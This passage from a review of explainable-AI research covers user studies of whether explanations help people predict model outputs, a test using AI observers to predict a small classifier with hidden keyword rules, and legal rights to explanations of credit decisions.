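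All the numbers in the table are correct, yet the average effect of Y appears there as both an adequate answer and a misleading one. The defence therefore works if the explanation measures the quantity the question is about. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* goes too far when it says that, with correlated variables, local explanations can't be meaningful unless they specify all interactions. Comparing 70 with 60 is meaningful to the patient on both medicines, however often doctors prescribe the two together.

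Even a narrowly stated purpose can be too broad, because a method can do well at one task and fail at another that sounds almost the same. Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew which change had altered the sentiment. They then tested whether attributions could pick out the internal features that had responded, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1. The attributions scored 0.79 when the edit added an emotional clause, but only 0.52 when it deleted an emotional word. Someone who tested the method only on additions would have had no reason to expect it to fail on deletions.

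## Do these explanations help people predict what a model will do?

People predict a model's output better when they see a short, simple formula, but other explanations have helped less, and some have made people worse at spotting mistakes. Researchers usually test this by forward simulation, in which people look at a case, often with an explanation, and predict the model's output. Someone who predicts well has probably learned something true about the model, while someone who only says the explanation was clear may not have. The largest set of experiments used a model with no interactions, which should be the easiest kind to explain.

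### Apartment prices from a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear regression. Some had a model with two variables, and others had one with eight. About half of each group could see the formula, while the rest saw only its predictions. The formula with two variables was

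price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models' predictions, after rounding, were the same for all but one apartment. Differences in people's answers therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the formula with two variables guessed the model's predictions best, while those who could see the formula with eight variables did worse even than those who saw no formula.

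According to Halford's theory, a long additive formula should be tedious but not especially hard. But working out one prediction took eight multiplications and a running total, and many participants probably didn't attempt it, so tedium can evidently keep people from working out a prediction, just as difficulty can.

Understanding the model better did not improve people's estimates. People who saw the short formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw eight variables and no formula. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have improved their estimates, because it was more accurate than they were.

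The researchers also included apartments for which the model's price was far too high. One had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000, or about $1.5 million. The price is too high because the model leaves out the interaction between bedrooms and bathrooms. It adds $350,000 for a third bathroom whether the apartment has one bedroom or four, although that bathroom is worth much less in a one-bedroom apartment.

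People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not, even though they could see the $350,000. A comparison group without a model gave lower and more sensible prices. The result was the same when 750 new participants saw prices scaled down to a tenth, closer to those in the rest of the country.

In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw a model, and the formula no longer made them worse at correcting mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that in the earlier experiments, the numbers in the formula may have distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. People may also have kept their estimates close to the last figure they had entered, their guess at the model's prediction. Those who knew the formula had guessed that prediction accurately, but it was too high.

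The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and showed some people a message in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less than those who did not. The message led people to correct it more, and seeing the formula then made no significant difference. The message worked by identifying which two variables to consider together, which a list of prices per variable can't do.

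These experiments tested non-experts on one type of model and one familiar task. They show that people can learn a two-variable additive formula. In a pilot study, people who had seen the formula began to estimate prices closer to the model's before they saw its prediction. But the experiments can't show how well people would understand an interaction, because none of the models tested had one.

### Working through a model by hand

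In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested models that do contain interactions. They asked 1,000 people to work out the yes-or-no answer of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. For the regression and the network, people filled in a worksheet that took them through the arithmetic. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer. People could see their earlier working but had no worksheet for the new calculation. Guessing would be right half the time on each question.

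These are the results for the 930 people who passed an attention check and said that they had tried their best:

| Model | Original case correct | Changed case correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People did no better than chance with neural networks on the changed case. They did best with trees, even though a tree can contain high-order interactions and a logistic regression of this kind is additive in the log-odds. To follow a tree, the reader only has to make one simple comparison at a time, such as whether an input is above 50, and take the right branch. The logistic regression required people to multiply by decimals and work out an exponential.

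Following one case through a tree is therefore a poor test of whether someone understands its interactions. A tree for the two medicines could split first on whether the patient takes X and then on whether they take Y. Anyone could follow it to the correct score of 60 for a patient on both without noticing that Y raises some patients' scores and lowers others'.

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations, such as comparisons and additions, needed to process each case. The count can vary between cases in the same model. In their example tree, one case took 17 operations and another took 32. People took longer as the count rose, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. Trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the count rose. People consistently failed on the largest neural networks, which needed more than 100 operations. No other type of model needed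 that many, so the cause could be either the length of the calculation or the type of model.

Longer explanations do not always reduce accuracy. Slack and colleagues describe six studies by Isaac Lage and others that used sets of if-then rules, with 150 people in each study. People took longer when the rules were more complex, but the researchers found no significant link between complexity and accuracy. Like a decision tree, a set of rules lets people check one condition at a time, so they can often stay accurate with a longer set by taking more time.

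### Explanations that are partly wrong

Researchers often judge an explanation by how closely it matches the model, and assume that a closer match helps people more. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 200 people. Each participant saw wavy line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A graph belonged to class A if it contained a certain peak and to class B if it had a certain valley. The peak or valley could be anywhere on the line, and the rest of the line had random bumps of similar size.

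A coloured band showed which part of the line the AI had supposedly used. The band was in the right place for one group, but the researchers shifted it for the other groups so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the real peak or valley. The band did not show whether to look for a peak or a valley, so people had to work that out from 20 practice graphs with feedback. They then classified 20 more graphs without feedback.

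| Share of the band in the right place | Average accuracy | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, a perfect band. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the results fit both no loss and a loss large enough to matter. The experiment had no group without a band, so it can't show whether the badly placed bands misled people or were merely useless.

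Scores in the group with perfect explanations were split, which the averages don't show. Of the 51 people in that group, 23 classified at least 16 of the 20 graphs correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance. Only about one person in 170 would get 16 or more right by guessing. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Worse explanations therefore reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than just making everyone a little less accurate.

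Of the 23 people who predicted accurately, only 12 named the right pattern. Nine named a wrong one, and two named none. Baer and colleagues suggest that some may have learned to use the band without understanding the AI's rule, or may have understood the rule without being able to put it into words. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured band and did not mention the line beneath it.

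This test was favourable in that the rule was simple and everyone had practice with feedback, but the graphs were abstract, so people could not use any knowledge of the subject. A cardiologist looking at a heart trace, by contrast, might know what to look for in the highlighted part.

### Feeling informed

People's opinions of an explanation are a weak guide to whether it helped them. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 59% of people given fully correct explanations agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 37% of the worst group, who predicted it barely better than chance. Ratings were correlated with accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, and then only modestly (between 0.28 and 0.43).

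One way to check for this problem is to give some people a fake explanation. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) did this with 796 people in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*. Participants saw explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and chose the one they thought would be more accurate. Both models were used on New York listings, but one was trained on New York data and the other on Los Angeles data. Each explanation was a bar chart with one number per variable. The numbers came from SHAP, came from the coefficients of one of two kinds of linear model, or were random.

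People chose the better model 54.8% of the time with random numbers and 61.6% of the time with SHAP. SHAP's advantage was about 3 percentage points in one version of the data and about 9 in the other. The two kinds of linear model did no better than random numbers in the raw results, at 50.9% and 54.2%.

Random bars contain no information, yet in the version where they seemed to work, people were right 60% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suggest that participants picked the model with the smaller error on the case they were looking at, which was the right choice in six of the ten cases. Without the random group, the researchers could have mistaken this shortcut for a benefit of the explanations.

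The charts showed between one and 19 variables, and the researchers found no evidence that the number made a difference. In the apartment experiments, people understood a model with two variables much better than one with eight, but they had a different task. How much an explanation should contain depends on the reader's task. Someone calculating a price has to use every number, while someone comparing two bar charts may look only at the longest bars.

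In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues reported that even professional data scientists often trusted SHAP plots and the curves of additive models too readily, and that few could accurately describe what the plots showed.

### Showing people an interaction

The explanations discussed so far gave one number per variable, highlighted part of the input, or set out the model's own calculation. None directly displayed an interaction. The standard display for a pair of variables is a heatmap, with one variable on each axis and colour showing the output. In the EUCA study of what lay users need from explanations, few participants could read such a heatmap.

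The FINCH display by Kleinau and colleagues avoids heatmaps by adding one variable at a time and averaging only over cases that resemble the chosen one. A grey curve for all cases stays on the screen. The newest curve is purple, and shading marks the gap between it and the previous curve. The previous purple curve fades, and older ones disappear.

Exact matches become rare as the user adds variables, so FINCH always includes at least the 50 most similar cases, or the most similar 5% of the data if that is more. Some of these may not be very similar, so the display also shows how their values are distributed.

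An optional view separates the new variable's main effect from its interactions. A dotted line shows the previous curve moved up or down by the main effect, which is where the new curve would be if the effects added. Any gap between the dotted line and the new curve is interaction.

For the patient on both medicines, with X on the horizontal axis, the grey curve rises from 55 for patients off X to 65 for those on it. Adding Y keeps only the patients on Y, who all score 60, so the new curve is flat. The main effect of Y is zero, so the dotted line lies on top of the grey curve. The gap between the new curve and the dotted line is +5 for patients off X and −5 for those on it, the same interaction as in the functional ANOVA decomposition.

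The directions are right, but the gap is only half of what each patient would gain or lose. The patient on both medicines would gain 10 points by stopping Y, but FINCH shows a gap of 5 because it compares patients on Y with all patients, half of whom take Y.

Kleinau and colleagues used FINCH to study a model of diabetes risk. Exercise was associated with lower risk, more so for women than for men. Among people with high blood pressure this benefit disappeared, and men and women had the same raised risk. The risk was higher still for those who were also obese, especially women. Each step is easy to follow as a comparison of two curves. But to say how blood pressure changes the interaction between exercise and sex, a reader has to remember the gaps between curves in earlier steps, not all of which are still on the screen.

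Five machine-learning experts tried the tool after a guided tutorial. They quickly understood what happened when they added one variable. Some needed help with further variables, but all could eventually interpret the curves. The view that separates main effects from interactions was the hardest part. All five struggled with it, and only three eventually felt they understood it.

The dotted line may be difficult because it shows what would have happened if the variables had not interacted, rather than the result for any real group of cases. The reader has to compare this hypothetical result with the actual one. The experts could see the effect of each filter without this comparison, but they could not separate out the interaction.

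The experts rated FINCH highly, at 82 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. The study had only five participants, one of whom had helped to define what the tool should do, so it is better evidence of where people get stuck than of how many do. It did not report how accurately the experts could predict the model's output. All of them kept changing a case's values to see how the prediction changed, which suggests that they found this a natural way to answer their questions.

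### A test with AI observers

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested directly whether information about interactions improves predictions, with AI models instead of people as observers. The observers had to predict the output of a small language model that read medical notes and judged whether each patient needed immediate treatment. Hidden rules made the small model treat a note as urgent if certain code words appeared, such as "saffron". Some rules required two words together, and others required any one of two or three words.

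The observers saw each note and a summary of an explanation, but not the rule. Ordinary attributions can't distinguish the two types of rule. Suppose the output is 1 for urgent and 0 otherwise, and compare a note that has both words with a note that has neither:

| Rule | Neither word | One word | Both words | Shapley value of each word | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
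| Both words are necessary | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 |

The attributions are identical under either rule, but removing one word changes the output only if the rule requires both. An observer can tell which rule applies from the sign of the interaction. Delaunay added the signs for pairs of words to the attributions and compared the observers' accuracy on 55 notes. In ten of these, the rule required both words but only one was present.

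| Observer | No explanation | Attributions | Attributions and signs | Correct on the ten notes, without and with signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.982 | 0 and 10 |
| Nimble-9B | 0.745 | 0.800 | 0.964 | 1 and 9 |
| Gemma4-8B | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.836 | 0 and 1 |
| Tev1-4B | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.800 | 0 and 1 |

Attributions alone hardly helped. The signs raised two observers' accuracy to nearly perfect, mostly because they stopped assuming that one word was enough. The other two observers had the same information but made almost no use of it. Size alone is unlikely to explain why Nimble-9B improved and Gemma4-8B did not, since they have 9 billion and 8 billion parameters.

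The test covers only one small target model and ten notes. It does show that the missing information was in the interactions, and that supplying it is not enough if the observer can't use it. People might do better or worse than these models. The rules were also clean, while a trained model may contain many weak interactions whose signs depend on the background data.

None of the studies described here compared how well people predicted a model after seeing explanations of interactions of different orders. The bar-graph experiment by Halford and his co-authors varied the order, but its participants read invented data, not explanations of a model. A similar experiment could explain interactions between two, three and four variables, using the same number of figures and about the same amount of text for each, then ask people to predict the model's output for new cases. This would show whether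 the limit of about four variables also applies to explanations, or whether people lose track sooner.

### Explanations that people are owed

US law requires a lender that refuses credit to give its main reasons, and the official commentary on the rule has long advised that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Halford's limit is a similar number, but it applies to variables that people have to relate to one another, whereas an applicant can read the reasons one at a time.

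A list of reasons for refusing a loan can also leave out what the applicant would have to change to be approved. Suppose a lender's model refuses someone with high debts and a short work history. The model might refuse anyone with either problem, or only people with both. The lender would give the same two reasons in each case, and their Shapley values would also be the same, by the same arithmetic as for the code words. But paying off the debts would lead to approval only in the second case.

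A single reason can sometimes express an interaction. The sample notice for US lenders includes "excessive obligations in relation to income", which combines two variables in a way that most applicants will understand. This chunking works because people already know how debt relates to income. A lender would find it harder to describe an unfamiliar interaction that its model learned from data.

European law puts more weight on what people can do with an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions. It mentions a right to an explanation only in its introductory recitals, so lawyers have disputed how binding that right is. The newer AI Act explicitly gives people a right to an explanation for some high-risk systems.

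State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, showed legal experts several explanations of an automated credit decision, including SHAP values. They collected nine questionnaires and interviewed six experts. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts' views on compliance depended closely on whether an explanation would help someone exercise their rights.

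The study has too few participants to show what lawyers in general think, but using an applicant's rights as the standard makes sense. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal has to find an error or an unfair reason, and a chart of contributions may reveal neither. State and colleagues also discuss how the company's interests differ from the applicant's, since the company chooses what to disclose and may want to protect trade secrets.

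Developers can make explanations easier to read by choosing more familiar variables. For *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people how well they understood each variable in two datasets, one about telephone customers and one about smokers. For each dataset, they trained one model on the five most informative variables and another on the five that people understood best from a larger set of informative variables. They used only five variables per model to keep the explanations short.

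A program then turned SHAP values into sentences about which variables supported a prediction and which counted against it. People preferred the version with familiar variables more often than chance when they compared the two side by side, but the difference was not significant when they rated the explanations separately. These results are opinions rather than predictions, so they don't show that anyone understood the models better. The sentences also treated each variable separately, although the models were random forests, which can contain interactions among all five.

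A contrastive explanation, which State and colleagues also showed their experts, may suit an applicant better. It presents a similar case with a different outcome, such as an applicant with lower debts whom the model would approve. The model's result for that case already includes any interactions, so the applicant doesn't have to know whether the variables' effects can be added together. But the applicant learns only about the change in the example. If they can't reduce their debts that far, they need another example or a chance to try other values.
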